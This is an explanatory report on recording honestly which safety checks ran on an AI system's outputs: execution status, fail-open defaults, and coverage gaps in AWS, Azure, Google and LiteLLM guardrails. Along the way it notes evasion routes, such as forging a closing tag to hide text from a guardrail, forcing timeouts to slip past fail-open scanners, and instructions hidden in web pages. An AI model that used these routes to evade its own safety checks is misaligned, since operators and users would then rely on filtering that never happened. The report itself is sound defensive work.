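# Honest Reporting of Which Safety Checks Ran on an AI System's Outputs

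## What safety checks do and what a report about them can claim

A safety check is an automated or human test of an AI system's input, output or actions, meant to find or stop something harmful. Vendors usually sell these tests as guardrails or filters. Some check for hateful or violent text, others for personal data, attempts to get the model to ignore its instructions, or statements that the source documents don't support. Public chatbots often run several checks at once, as do AI agents, which take actions through software tools as well as writing text.

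Safety checks fail in ordinary ways, such as timing out or stopping halfway through a document. The person reading the reply can't see these failures and usually has only the company's word that the checks protect them. An honest report would have to cover which checks ran on that particular reply, how much of it they processed, and why anyone should believe the record.

In this report, the provider is the party that supplies the model or the checking service, and the operator is the party that builds and runs the application the user sees. For example, if a bank puts a customer assistant on its website using a model and filters rented from a cloud company, the bank is the operator and the cloud company is its provider.

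### One request, start to finish

Suppose a customer asks the bank's assistant about mortgage fees, and the bank's application passes the question to the provider. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells a set of checks called Bedrock Guardrails, and AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* describes what happens next. AWS tests the question against every policy the operator has configured, in parallel to save time. If the question violates one, the customer gets a prepared refusal and AWS discards the model's work. Otherwise, AWS tests the model's answer too. If the answer violates a policy, AWS replaces it with a prepared message or masks the offending details, such as an account number. If the answer violates no policy, AWS returns it unchanged to the bank's application, which shows it to the customer.

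In this arrangement, the provider runs the model and both checks. The operator still strongly influences whether the checks run, because the bank's software must specify the guardrail when it calls the model.

Other products divide the work differently. OpenAI publishes a library that wraps the checks around the model call inside the operator's own program. OpenAI's *Quickstart* describes one stage that runs before the model starts, one that runs alongside it, and one that checks the text it has written. The second stage is confusingly named "input", so an operator might wrongly assume that an input check finishes before the model starts.

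When an assistant uses a tool to look up a balance or send an email, the model proposes the action and the operator's software typically carries it out. A filter that checks only the customer's question and the final reply may miss the action. Microsoft's documentation for Foundry, its AI development platform, therefore lists four points at which an operator can check an agent: the user's input, the tool call, the tool's response and the final output. The Agent Control Specification, an open standard that Microsoft introduced in June 2026, has eight. Its additions include the agent's start-up and shutdown and the moments before and after each call to the model.

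That specification also splits one check among several components. The operator's runtime (the program that hosts the agent) provides a snapshot of the session so far. Classifiers add evidence, such as a finding that the text contains personal data. A policy engine, which applies written rules to structured facts, then decides whether to allow, warn, deny or escalate. The runtime has to enforce that decision, because even a correct "deny" has no effect otherwise.

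Sometimes a person does the checking. In an example from OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, an agent wants to cancel a customer's order. The run pauses before the tool executes, the application approves or rejects the cancellation, and the same run resumes. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of how developers trace what agents do, separates checks that run before, during and after an action. The last group serves debugging, audit and recovery. A check that runs after a payment has been made can find a mistake but can't prevent it.

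A safety check can examine only what passes through it. In *guardscope*, Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari U (2026) ran real controls on agents and compared the controls' records with activity observed at the operating system's kernel. Some actions, such as writing directly to a file, bypassed controls that were working correctly on the tool calls they received.

### Objectives, controls, guardrails and evidence

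A bank may list its policy document, its filter and its log file together as "safeguards", although they do different jobs. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (Koch, 2026) separates four things that people often conflate. A governance objective is a goal, such as protecting customers' personal data. A technical control is a mechanism that serves the goal, such as login credentials that let the bank's assistant open only the current customer's account. A runtime guardrail is a technical control that intervenes while the system is running, by allowing, denying, delaying, escalating or reshaping an action. Assurance evidence shows which controls exist, whether they ran and what effect they had. It includes logs, signed statements, audit traces and incident reports.

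Koch uses a purchasing agent to show why it matters to separate rules that software can check from rules that need judgment. "Only approved vendors may receive purchase orders" can become a guardrail because the software can look up the vendor before it sends the order, and a signed trace of the lookup can serve as evidence. "Supplier ranking should remain fair" can't, because fairness takes open-ended judgment, so Koch assigns it to the design of the ranking, periodic audits and human review. The paper offers a method and a worked example rather than an experiment, but the distinction doesn't depend on experimental results. Koch also points out that an organisation can satisfy a governance framework on paper while its deployed agent has no meaningful runtime controls.

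A report on safety checks is part of the assurance evidence. At best, it shows what the guardrails did, and a log of completed checks isn't enough on its own to show whether the bank met its objective.

### Five claims that people run together

"Our assistant is protected by a personal-data filter" could mean that the filter exists, that the operator switched it on, that it ran on a given output, that it found nothing there, or that the output is safe. Each of these claims is stronger than the one before, and a reader who is told the first can easily come to believe the last.

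A safety check can exist without being turned on. TrueFoundry sells a gateway that sits between applications and AI models. To set up a guardrail on it, an operator registers the guardrail and then writes a policy that attaches it to requests. TrueFoundry states that registration alone does not apply the guardrail to any traffic. An operator who stopped after registering the guardrail could truthfully list it in an inventory even though it checked no requests.

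Switching a check on doesn't guarantee that it runs on a given output. In OpenAI's agent software, where one agent can hand work to another, output guardrails run only for the agent that produces the final output. If a bank attached a personal-data check to an agent that drafts text for a second agent to finish, the check would not run on the reply the customer reads. In Microsoft's Foundry, an operator can assign an agent a groundedness control, which tests whether source material supports an answer. Foundry doesn't yet support that control for agents, so, according to Microsoft, it has no effect there.

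A safety check can run and find a problem without changing or blocking the output. AWS offers a "detect" mode, in which a guardrail examines the content and returns its findings but takes no action. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* recommends this mode for trying out settings without affecting customers. In detect mode, a reply that contains someone's home address will still be sent, so a report can truthfully state that "the personal-data check ran on this reply" even though the address was disclosed.

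Better record-keeping can't close the last gap, which is between finding nothing and being safe. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026), Jin, Duan and colleagues present a system that proves cryptographically that a particular check ran, and they also measure how accurate the checks were. Llama Guard 3, a content classifier that Meta released in 2024, caught 54 per cent of the unsafe items in a set of chat examples. Of the items it passed as safe, 13 per cent were unsafe.

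That second figure depends heavily on how much of the material is unsafe. The published rates imply that roughly 23 per cent of the test items were unsafe, and a bank's customers presumably send a smaller share. If 100 of 10,000 messages are unsafe and the classifier performs as it did in the test, it misses 46 of the unsafe messages and correctly passes about 8,800 of the safe ones, so only about one pass in 190 is wrong. "Found nothing" is then much better evidence that any single message is safe, although the classifier still misses nearly half of the unsafe ones. A stronger classifier would miss fewer, but Jin and colleagues warn against advertising proof that a check ran as proof of safety, whichever check it is.

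### Execution status, and what happens when a check fails

A check's execution status records whether it completed, was skipped or failed to finish, and is separate from its finding. Two completed checks have the same status even if one found an account number and the other found nothing. A check that timed out has a status but no finding. Cloud providers' status fields vary in how well they separate status from findings.

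Some software records the same result for a check that failed to run and a check that found nothing. In the default mode of OpenAI's guardrails library, both return "false" for whether the check was triggered, so a reader who sees only that value can't tell whether the check ran properly or couldn't execute because of, for instance, a misspelled model name.

The same default is an example of failing open, which means that the system lets content through when a check cannot run. A system that fails closed blocks the content instead. *CWE-636*, an entry in the public catalogue of software weaknesses maintained by the American non-profit MITRE, describes failing open as a design that responds to an error by falling back to a less secure state than it needed to. At the least, this gives administrators "a false sense of security". Designers usually do it to keep the product working and reduce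 support costs.

That motive is understandable. If a bank's system fails closed, an outage in the checking service also takes down the assistant, even for customers with harmless questions. Redpanda, a data infrastructure company, accepts that risk and has its AI gateway reject a request when it can't complete an evaluation. OpenAI likewise advises operators doing sensitive security work to fail closed if a review times out.

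"Fail-safe" can mean opposite things. OpenAI uses it for the library's default, which fails open, and calls the strict alternative "Fail-Secure". MITRE uses "failing safe" for the opposite of failing open. If an operator says its checks are fail-safe, it's worth asking what happens to the reply when a check errors.

Neither policy changes the execution status. A check that timed out has timed out, whether or not the customer got an answer.

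### Coverage and assurance

Coverage is the fraction of what should have been checked that actually was. A coverage figure needs a unit, since a filter can run on every request and still read only some of the characters in each. It also needs a list of the checks required for a given request. Without that list, an operator could drop a failed check from the count and report that everything ran. High coverage doesn't mean the checks led to good decisions. When Toyoda and colleagues count an action as checked, they mean only that it crossed a point where a control could evaluate it.

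Assurance level describes how strong the grounds are for believing a report, whatever the report contains. Definitions of assurance vary. The glossary of the US standards agency NIST lists several under *Security Assurance*, and most of them concern confidence that security controls work, so a report of a failed check could hardly carry high assurance. Another entry defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence" in a claim, which could be the claim that a check failed. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of leading AI companies, uses this second sense. Its levels describe how confident the auditors are in their conclusion, so auditors could in principle conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

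On the second definition, coverage and assurance are independent. Suppose a filter reads only the first 500 characters of a 50,000-character document, and the provider issues an accurate record of this with a cryptographic signature, which lets outsiders confirm who issued the record and that nobody has altered it. If the provider is trustworthy, assurance is high, but coverage is only 1 per cent. Now suppose an operator announces on its website, without logs to support the claim, that its filter read every character of every document last month. If the claim is true, coverage was 100 per cent, but outsiders have little reason to believe it.

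Signing the first record again with better keys would not increase the number of characters read. Toyoda and colleagues' software treats coverage and verification separately. If a test runs without the independent kernel sensor, the software still classifies the results but labels all of them self-reported and unverified, so the same coverage figure can appear with or without that label.

### The bank's assistant

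The bank's assistant has five required checks. For one request, it produces a 4,000-character reply with a 6,000-character PDF attached, and the personal-data check must scan both.

| Required check | What it looks for | What happened on this request |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | Hateful, violent or sexual material | Completed |
| Self-harm | Content that encourages or describes self-harm | Completed |
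| Personal data | Names, addresses, account numbers and similar details | Read the 4,000-character reply; did not read the 6,000-character PDF |
| Prompt attack | Attempts to override the assistant's instructions | Completed |
| Grounding | Statements that the bank's documents do not support | Timed out |

The bank is invented, but its checks are standard products. Microsoft lists all five kinds for models in Foundry, and banking is one of the uses that AWS suggests in *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*.

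Both failures are also realistic. Checking facts can be slow. In tests by Jin and colleagues, a tool that verified claims by searching the web took about 16 seconds on average on an ordinary server, compared with 0.4 seconds for the content classifier. A grounding check that consults only the bank's own documents should be quicker, but it has more to do than a filter that classifies text. The checking interface described in AWS's documentation accepts text, PNG and JPEG, but not PDF. A bank using it would have to extract the PDF's text and submit that separately, which a developer could easily forget to do.

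## How systems record whether a check ran

The bank could fill in the last column of that table only if its checking services returned a record of what they did. Cloud companies publish the format of these records, so an operator can find out in advance how a timeout would appear in them. Microsoft, Google and the makers of the LiteLLM gateway have each documented a design, and the designs handle the same failure quite differently.

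### Azure OpenAI: an error inside a successful response

Microsoft rents out OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, with a content filter that examines both the user's prompt and the model's reply. The operator's program can tell how a request went mainly from the HTTP status code and the finish reason. The status code, a number that web servers attach to every response, is 200 if the request succeeded and 400 if the server rejected it. The finish reason, a label for why the model stopped writing, is "stop" if the model reached a natural end, "length" if it ran out of room, and "content_filter" if the filter intervened.

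Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes what the operator sees for each filtering outcome. If the filter blocks the prompt, the request fails with a 400 error. If it blocks the reply, the status is 200, the finish reason is "content_filter", and the text is usually missing. If the reply passes, the status is 200, the finish reason is "stop" or "length", and the response contains no moderation details.

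If Azure's content filter is down or too slow, Azure sends the reply anyway. The HTTP status is still 200 and the finish reason looks normal. The only sign that the reply wasn't filtered is an error object attached to it, with the message "The contents are not filtered". Microsoft advises developers to check for this object. A program that doesn't will show the customer an unfiltered reply and log the request as a success.

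The record of a successful check can contain less than the record of a failed one. The operator then has to infer from the absence of an error that a filter ran, but an error can be missing for other reasons. For instance, if the operator's logging software keeps only the text and the status code, every reply in the log looks filtered.

According to Microsoft's *Guardrail annotations (classic)*, newer versions of the interface return results for every request, including the ones that pass. A harmless reply gets a rating of "safe" for hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm. An operator who uses one of these versions can therefore count a reply as filtered only if all four ratings are present.

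The operator also needs to check the right field for the error object. In October 2024, Microsoft's *Content filtering* showed it in `content_filter_result`. By April 2026, the documented field was `content_filter_results`, with an added "s", which also holds the ordinary ratings.

*Azure OpenAI Content Filter Result is always content_filter_error* (henry_coding101, 2025), a January 2025 post on Microsoft's forum, describes a filter that failed on a model's replies. The developer was building a blocklist for a Cantonese term for wrist-cutting. The list blocked prompts containing the term but not replies. In the reply the developer posted, the model mistook the term for hand-clapping and gave a harmless explanation. The explanation contained the term, so the filter should have blocked it. Instead, `content_filter_result` held an error, `content_filter_results` was empty, and the finish reason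 was "stop". The ratings for the prompt were all present and normal, so the filter had apparently failed only on the reply.

A program that followed the 2026 documentation and looked only in `content_filter_results` would find no error in that response. Microsoft may since have changed the service as well as the documentation, but a careful operator would check both fields and treat an empty set of ratings as a failure.

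One post shows that this failure is possible but not how common it is, because developers whose filters work have no reason to post. The "always" in its title suggests a persistent fault in one developer's set-up, and nobody from Microsoft explained it in the thread. *GPT-4 content_filter_error*, a January 2024 thread on OpenAI's forum, contains a response with the same pattern of fields. That reply was also empty, so the missing filter exposed nobody to unfiltered text.

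### Model Armor: separate fields for status and finding

Google's screening service, Model Armor, separates execution status from findings more fully. It returns a structured result for text that an operator sends, and Google Cloud's *SanitizationResult* defines the result's fields. The overall finding, `filterMatchState`, is MATCH_FOUND if at least one filter found something and NO_MATCH_FOUND if none did. The overall execution status, `invocationResult`, is SUCCESS if every filter ran, PARTIAL if some didn't, and FAILURE if none did. Each filter also has its own status and finding.

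Google Cloud's *Sanitize prompts and responses* has an example in which five filters examine an unsafe prompt. All five have the status EXECUTION_SUCCESS. Two report a match, one for dangerous content and one for an attempt to manipulate the model, and the other three report none. The full result therefore shows both that every filter ran and what each one found.

A developer who checks only `filterMatchState` could pass a text that no filter had examined. Google describes NO_MATCH_FOUND as "input passed all filters", which is true only if all the filters ran. If the personal-data filter fails and the others find nothing, then by Google's definitions `filterMatchState` will be NO_MATCH_FOUND and `invocationResult` will be PARTIAL. If every filter fails, `invocationResult` will be FAILURE, but `filterMatchState` will presumably still be NO_MATCH_FOUND, since it has no working value for "unknown".

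Promptfoo makes a tool for testing AI applications. Its guide *Testing Google Cloud Model Armor* recommends treating PARTIAL and FAILURE results as "indeterminate rather than clean". This seems right, and it takes only one extra line of code.

Google's status for a single filter is less precise. It has two values in use, EXECUTION_SUCCESS and EXECUTION_SKIPPED, and Google lists a server error and a permission problem as possible causes of a skip. Most people would call a server error a failure. The two causes also need different responses from the operator, because a server error may clear up within a minute, whereas a missing permission disables the filter on every request until somebody grants it. Google's format includes an optional message that can explain the skip.

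Operators can also configure Model Armor to ignore some failures. The template that stores their choice of filters can include a setting called `ignorePartialInvocationFailures`. Google Cloud's definition says that if it is true, "partial detector failures should be ignored", but doesn't make clear whether `invocationResult` would still be PARTIAL. Google copies the setting into the metadata of each result, so someone who reads an old record can see which rule applied. An operator could easily turn the setting on by accident, because the sample command in Google Cloud's *Create and manage templates* includes it and developers often copy sample commands.

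All of these fields are for operators who call Model Armor directly. Many will instead use Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, Google's service for running its Gemini models, which calls Model Armor for them. Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* lists three conditions under which the platform skips the screening and carries on with the request:

- Model Armor isn't available in the region where the platform is running.
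- Model Armor is temporarily unreachable.
- An error occurs inside Model Armor.

Google acknowledges that this can "occasionally expose unscreened prompts or responses". But if the operator has chosen to block violations, the platform reports configuration errors such as missing permissions, and if the operator's template doesn't exist in the region that handles the request, the request fails.

When the platform skips the screening, the operator may have trouble finding out. Replies that arrive this way don't include a result for each filter, so a normal reply doesn't prove that any screening took place, as Promptfoo points out. To see the screening results, the operator has to turn on Cloud Logging, a separate product.

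The platform also has its own safety filters, but it doesn't apply them if the request names a Model Armor template. Google doesn't mention switching them back on when Model Armor fails, so some requests might get neither check.

An operator can also attach Model Armor to a load balancer, which distributes incoming traffic among servers. The default there is the opposite. According to Google Cloud's *Configure an extension to call a Google service*, if Model Armor times out or fails, the load balancer stops the request and usually returns a 500, the code for a server error. The operator can choose to fail open instead, which lets the traffic continue unscreened. Google recommends leaving that option off when security is the priority, yet both sample configurations on the same page turn it on. An operator who reports that "Model Armor screens our traffic" has therefore not disclosed what happens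 when Model Armor fails, which depends on the traffic's route and perhaps on whether an engineer copied a sample configuration.

### LiteLLM: a mark on the reply

LiteLLM is a gateway to models from many companies. It can send the text that passes through it to outside checking services, such as Prisma AIRS from the security company Palo Alto Networks. LiteLLM's *PANW Prisma AIRS* lets the operator choose what happens when Prisma AIRS can't complete a scan. The default is "block", and the alternative is "allow". The outcome also depends on what went wrong:

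| What happened | Operator chose "block" | Operator chose "allow" |
|---|---|---|
| Bad credentials, no permission or an invalid security profile | Block, code 500 | Block, code 500 |
| Too many requests, a timeout, a network error or a server error | Block, code 500 | Let through, marked ":unscanned" |
| The scan ran and found prohibited content | Block, code 400 | Block, code 400 |

When LiteLLM blocks a request, the status code shows whether the scan broke down (500) or found something (400). The "allow" setting covers only problems that may go away by themselves. If it also covered bad credentials, one mistyped key could switch off scanning for months while the application appeared to work normally.

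The most useful feature is the mark LiteLLM puts in the `X-LiteLLM-Applied-Guardrails` header, a line of data that is sent with a web response but that users don't normally see. The header contains the guardrail's name after a successful scan, and `panw-airs:unscanned` after a failed scan that the operator has chosen to allow. The operator gets an explicit record in both cases, whereas an Azure operator may have to rely on the absence of an error.

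The header's name, which means "applied guardrails", is misleading because the list can include a guardrail that LiteLLM failed to apply. A program that only searches the header for "panw-airs" would count an unscanned reply as scanned. The bank's customer won't see the header unless the bank's application displays it as a notice.

A failed scan can be harder to record when the reply is streamed, meaning that the user sees it appear a few words at a time. If a scan fails during streaming and the operator has chosen "allow", LiteLLM passes on the original text. Web servers normally send headers before the text, so by then it may be too late to add the mark, and LiteLLM's documentation doesn't describe another way to record the failure.

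### Two failure settings with opposite defaults

LiteLLM can mark only the failures it detects. Fiddler, which sells checks for leaked passwords and personal data, explains in its guide for LiteLLM users how the gateway can miss a failure.

Fiddler connects through an interface that LiteLLM offers to any checking service. LiteLLM's *Generic Guardrail API* describes two settings for failures, and both fail closed by default. `unreachable_fallback` applies when LiteLLM can't reach the checking service, and `fail_on_error` applies to any error. If an operator relaxes either setting, LiteLLM logs each unchecked request at the highest urgency level, with an identifier for the request. An operator who leaves both settings alone could reasonably believe that no unchecked request will get through.

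Fiddler has its own setting, `failure_mode`, which fails open by default. It covers problems inside Fiddler's service, such as a detection model that times out or a text that exceeds the size limit. When one of these occurs, Fiddler sends LiteLLM a 200 status and a normal verdict. Because LiteLLM receives no error, its strict settings don't take effect, and the request proceeds unscanned. The gateway's log presumably records an ordinary pass.

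Fiddler discloses all this. It keeps the open default to avoid disrupting existing customers, but recommends setting `failure_mode` to closed. Even then, the operator needs LiteLLM 1.91.0 or later, because earlier versions accept the `fail_on_error` setting but silently ignore it. A configuration file with three strict settings therefore shows what the operator asked for, which may differ from what the software did.

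Changing the default would protect Fiddler's customers, but Fiddler could also fix the record by letting the request through and reporting that the scan failed. Mend's *Error handling* documents a guardrails library that does this. Like OpenAI's library, it continues by default after a check hits an error and returns "false" for whether the check was triggered. But it also sets a field called `execution_failed` to true, so the operator can count the failures later, whichever policy was in force.

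### Weighing failing open against failing closed

Suppose the content classifier from the earlier example, which caught 54 of the 100 unsafe messages in a batch of 10,000, also times out at random on one message in every 1,000. Over 185,000 messages, it would time out 185 times. About two of those 185 messages would be unsafe, and the classifier would have caught one of them. Failing open lets that one message through, in addition to the roughly 850 unsafe messages that the classifier misses anyway. Failing closed stops it, but it also refuses more than 180 harmless messages. If the worst that can happen is a rude reply, a bank probably has little reason to turn away so many customers.

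The answer changes if a single miss could do serious harm. *PolicyGuard* (2026) presents a tool that looks for confidential data in what programmers send to AI coding assistants. The tool blocks a message if its classifier takes longer than ten seconds, returns unreadable output or can't be reached. The paper's reasoning is that a leak is irreversible, while a false alarm only inconveniences a developer. A company could well accept 180 interruptions to prevent one leak of its customers' records.

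The answer also changes if the failures aren't random. An attacker who knows that a system fails open has a reason to make its checks fail. With Fiddler's default setting, a very long message might be enough, since text beyond the size limit counts as a failure. With LiteLLM's "allow" setting, an attacker could try flooding the scanner until it starts refusing requests. The unscanned messages would then be much more dangerous than average, and the calculation above would badly understate the harm.

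Partly for this reason, security engineers tend to favour failing closed. In 2025, OWASP, a non-profit that ranks the most serious risks to web applications, added a category called "Mishandling of Exceptional Conditions" to its list. Authgear's *OWASP Top 10 2025*, a software vendor's guide, lists failing open as one of the faults in this category. *Countermind* (2025), a proposed security design for language models, also fails closed by default, though it allows that failing open might suit less critical systems that need to stay available.

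Failing closed also slows responses, because the system has to hold each message until the check finishes. The operator must decide how long to wait. Google puts Model Armor's usual delay at about 250 milliseconds and lets load-balancer customers set a limit of up to one second. A short limit keeps the application fast but causes more timeouts, and under a fail-closed policy each timeout is a refusal. Retrying helps only if users are willing to wait longer. LiteLLM gives each retry the full time limit again, so a five-second limit with one retry can mean a ten-second wait.

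Streaming makes failing closed even harder, because the system can't take back words the user has already read. In Fiddler's set-up, the first words reach the user in about a second, but checking the finished reply can take up to twelve seconds. With the default settings, when a reply fails the check, the user therefore receives the whole reply, followed by an error message. Fiddler advises operators who need reliable enforcement to turn streaming off.

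An operator can set a different policy for each check. The bank could fail closed on personal data, because it can't undo a disclosure. It could fail open on grounding and add a notice that it hasn't compared the answer with its own documents. The bank's software can display this notice only if the system has recorded that the grounding check timed out.

### The smallest useful set of statuses

Four statuses are enough for an honest record:

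| Status | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Completed | The check ran on this content and returned a finding |
| Skipped | The system never called the check on this content |
| Failed | The system called the check but got no usable finding |
| Unknown | The record doesn't show which of these happened |

Google's format shows why "skipped" and "failed" should be separate statuses. A skipped check usually means somebody needs to change the configuration or write code, while a failed one may work on the next request. The difference is whether the system called the check. For example, the check is skipped if the agent platform runs in a region without Model Armor, because there is no service to call, but it has failed if Model Armor exists there and doesn't answer.

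An "unknown" status is necessary because operators often see only part of what happened. When a reply comes through Google's agent platform with logging off, the operator has no basis for recording the screening as "completed", even if it almost certainly ran.

Other details can go in separate fields. A timeout and a rejected password are reasons for a failure, and "blocked" describes what the system did to the content afterwards. The set doesn't need a "partial" status either, as long as the record has one entry for each check on each piece of content. Each entry needs a number for coverage, meaning how much of the piece the check read.

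The record should contain a finding only if the status is "completed". Otherwise, the finding should stay blank rather than read "false" or "no match".

For the bank's request, suppose that the completed checks found nothing and that the bank lets replies through when grounding fails. The record would look like this:

| Check | Content | Status | Finding | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | Reply | Completed | Nothing found | |
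| Self-harm | Reply | Completed | Nothing found | |
| Personal data | Reply | Completed | Nothing found | |
| Personal data | PDF | Skipped | | The bank's software did not extract the text |
| Prompt attack | Customer's question | Completed | Nothing found | |
| Grounding | Reply | Failed | | Timed out |

The five required checks produce six entries, because the personal-data check had two pieces of content to read. Two of the entries are incomplete, for reasons that differ in how they can be resolved. The bank will have the same gap with every PDF until a developer adds the missing extraction step, but the grounding check may succeed on the next question without any change to the system. If the self-harm filter's response were missing from the bank's log, the status in that row should be "unknown", even if the filter very probably ran.

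## How much of the output and the session was checked

The coverage number in each entry of the bank's record comes from a short formula:

coverage = units checked ÷ units that should have been checked

A unit can be a character, an image, a message, a request or a whole conversation. It counts as checked only if the check returned a finding about it, so text still being processed when the classifier timed out doesn't count.

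The bank's personal-data check read the 4,000-character reply but not the 6,000-character PDF, so it covered 4,000 of 10,000 characters, or 40 per cent. If the bank leaves the PDF out of the total, coverage is 100 per cent. If it counts pieces of content instead of characters, coverage is one out of two, or 50 per cent. All three figures are arithmetically correct, but the 100 per cent figure is misleading because the bank's own list requires the check to scan the PDF.

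The bank could publish the misleading figure by accident. Its software never extracted the PDF's text, so a program that counts the characters sent for checking would leave the PDF out of the total and get 4,000 out of 4,000.

### Bedrock's two counts

Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails can return both the amount of content checked and the total amount. These counts are in a field called `guardrailCoverage`, which AWS's *GuardrailInvocationMetrics* lists next to the processing time and usage counts. AWS's *GuardrailCoverage* divides the field into text characters and images, each with a `guarded` count and a `total`.

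According to AWS's *GuardrailImageCoverage*, the image total includes every image in the request, guarded or not. If a customer uploads five photos and the guardrail examines three, the counts are 3 guarded and 5 total. AWS's *GuardrailTextCharactersCoverage* defines the text total more vaguely, as "the total text characters by the guardrail coverage".

AWS's *Include a guardrail with the Converse API* gives the example of a playlist app whose operator has banned heavy metal. The app uses Converse, an interface for holding conversations with a model. Its prompt contains the operator's instruction, "Only answer with a list of songs.", and the user's request, "Create a playlist of heavy metal songs." The operator has put only the request in a `guardContent` block, which marks text for checking. The guardrail blocks the request, and a sample record for the app shows 39 characters guarded out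 of 72 in total. The request is 39 characters long and the instruction is 33, so marking only part of the prompt lowers `guarded` but leaves `total` unchanged.

Dividing the two counts gives 54 per cent coverage, but coverage was 100 per cent if only the user's request needed checking. The operator wrote the instruction and had no reason to check it for requests for heavy metal. AWS's total can be too large because it includes text that doesn't need a check, or too small because it leaves out text that AWS never received, such as the bank's PDF. Only the operator can supply the right total, because only the operator knows what should have been checked.

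Operators have sensible reasons to mark only part of a prompt for checking. AWS's *Apply tags to user input to filter content*, which covers an older interface that uses XML tags for this, notes that the operator's instructions and trusted search results may not need checking, and that the guardrail may have already checked earlier messages. Checking less text is also faster and cheaper.

If no message contains a `guardContent` block, the guardrail checks all the messages. According to AWS, once any message contains one, the guardrail checks only the text inside the blocks. A developer who marks one sentence to make sure it is checked could therefore switch off checking for the rest of the conversation. The same rule applies to XML tags, so if the tag is always the same, a user who knows it can type the closing tag and put malicious text after it, where the guardrail won't check it. AWS recommends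 a new random tag for every request.

The rule also has exceptions, so two checks in one guardrail can read different amounts of the same prompt. In one of AWS's Converse examples, a grounding check reads only the marked text, while a filter for banned words reads the unmarked text too. On the older interface, if the operator uses no tags, the filter for prompt attacks doesn't work, but the guardrail's other filters read the whole prompt.

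A single pair of counts can't show how much each check covered. The usage counts help a little. In the playlist example, they show one unit of work for banned topics and none for harmful content, banned words, personal data or grounding, so the figure of 39 out of 72 describes only the topic check.

Since April 2026, a company's central security team has been able to overrule its developers' marks about which text to check. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails supports cross-account safeguards with centralized control and management* describes two settings for a guardrail that the team imposes on all of the company's accounts. "Comprehensive" checks everything, regardless of the marks, and "Selective" follows them. AWS calls Comprehensive the safer default for teams that don't want to rely on developers to mark the right text.

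### Replies that reach the user before the check

When a reply is streamed, how much of it has been checked changes from moment to moment. By default, Azure OpenAI holds back each chunk of text until it has been checked, so the user sees only checked text. Azure also offers an asynchronous mode, which sends text as soon as the model produces it and checks it afterwards. If the text breaks a rule, Microsoft guarantees a signal within about 1,000 characters of the offending passage, and Azure then stops the stream. In 2023, Microsoft restricted this mode to approved customers to ensure responsible use (Microsoft, 2023), but it has since opened the mode to everyone.

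In asynchronous mode, Azure sends the ratings in separate messages that contain no text. Each message has three positions, counted in characters from the start of the prompt. `start_offset` and `end_offset` mark the stretch of text that the ratings apply to, and `check_offset` marks how far Azure has fully checked. Microsoft publishes a real stream in which a user asks "What is color?":

| Step | What Azure sends | Text the ratings apply to | Fully checked up to |
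|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ratings for the question, all "safe" | The question | |
| 2 | The first words of the answer, unrated | | |
| 3 | Ratings, all "safe" | 44 to 198 | 44 |
| 4 | The rest of the answer, then the finish reason "stop" | | |
| 5 | Ratings, all "safe" | 44 to 571 | 506 |
| 6 | An end-of-stream marker | | |

The answer presumably begins at position 44, after the question and some hidden formatting. At step 3, then, Azure has provisionally rated about 150 characters of the answer "safe" but hasn't fully checked any of it. Microsoft warns in its documentation that several messages may cover the same text.

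By step 5 the answer is complete at about 527 characters, and Azure has fully checked 462 of them, or 88 per cent. A cautious operator would record 88 per cent, because Microsoft defines `check_offset` as the amount of text fully moderated, and in this stream it never reaches the end of the answer. An operator could argue for 100 per cent, since the last ratings apply to the whole answer and Microsoft describes the start and end positions as approximate.

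The last ratings also arrive after "stop". Since the answer is finished by then, a developer could easily write a program that closes the connection at "stop" and misses them.

In Microsoft's second stream, a user asks for the lyrics to "Hey Jude" and the model starts to supply them. In one message, Azure rates positions 65 to 1,056 "safe" for hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm. The next message reports protected material in the same text, sets `filtered` to true and ends the stream. By then the user may have received up to 991 characters of lyrics. "Filtered" here means only that Azure stopped sending more text. Microsoft recommends that the operator's application redact text that Azure flags late.

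A streamed reply therefore needs two coverage figures, one for the text checked before the user saw it and one for the text checked eventually. In Azure's default mode, both should be 100 per cent. In asynchronous mode, the first is zero and the second may still be 100 per cent. The first figure matters more for the bank's personal-data check, because a warning can't undo the disclosure once the user has seen the data.

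AWS has a similar asynchronous mode, but its guardrails can't mask sensitive information in that mode (*Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*). If the bank relied on masking to hide account numbers, a developer who switched to asynchronous mode to make the assistant faster would also turn off the masking.

NVIDIA's *Working with Streaming Output* describes a guardrail service that checks text in chunks of 200 tokens (words or parts of words) and by default sends each chunk to the user before checking it. Streaming is tempting because it is fast. In NVIDIA's test, the first token arrived after about 0.5 seconds on average with streaming on and 3.7 seconds with it off.

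### What a completed check can leave out

A check can finish without an error even if it was designed to read only part of a request. The documentation usually lists what the check leaves out, but the result the operator receives may not mention it.

**Earlier messages.** A chat application normally sends the model the whole conversation with each new user message. Microsoft states that, for chat requests, Azure checks the latest user message for hate, sexual content, violence, self-harm and prompt attacks. LiteLLM's connection to Prisma AIRS similarly scans only the latest user message by default when a request is in Anthropic's format. A bank that moved its assistant to an Anthropic model could thus reduce its coverage without changing its guardrail settings. LiteLLM lets the operator scan all the messages instead.

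Checking only the newest message makes sense if the filter checked each earlier one when it arrived. But if the filter timed out on the third message and the system let it through anyway, the model will reread that message on every later turn without the filter ever having checked it.

**Files and audio.** The bank could have the same gap with PDFs on Google's agent platform, even if its developers had switched on every available filter. Google Cloud doesn't support screening documents or file uploads when the platform calls Model Armor, and tells operators to send documents to Model Armor directly. The platform also screens only calls made through the `generateContent` method. AWS's *Concepts* lists text as the only type of content that a newer AWS checking interface accepts.

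Microsoft's filters don't cover audio models such as Whisper, which turns speech into text. If the bank used Whisper to transcribe customers' calls, the filters wouldn't check the transcripts at that stage, although they might later if the bank passed the text to another model.

**Tools.** An agent that searches the web or reads email gets much of its least trustworthy text from tools. For example, an attacker can hide instructions in a web page that the agent loads. When an operator attaches a guardrail to a Converse request, AWS doesn't check tool results, tool descriptions, or the arguments the model writes when it calls a tool.

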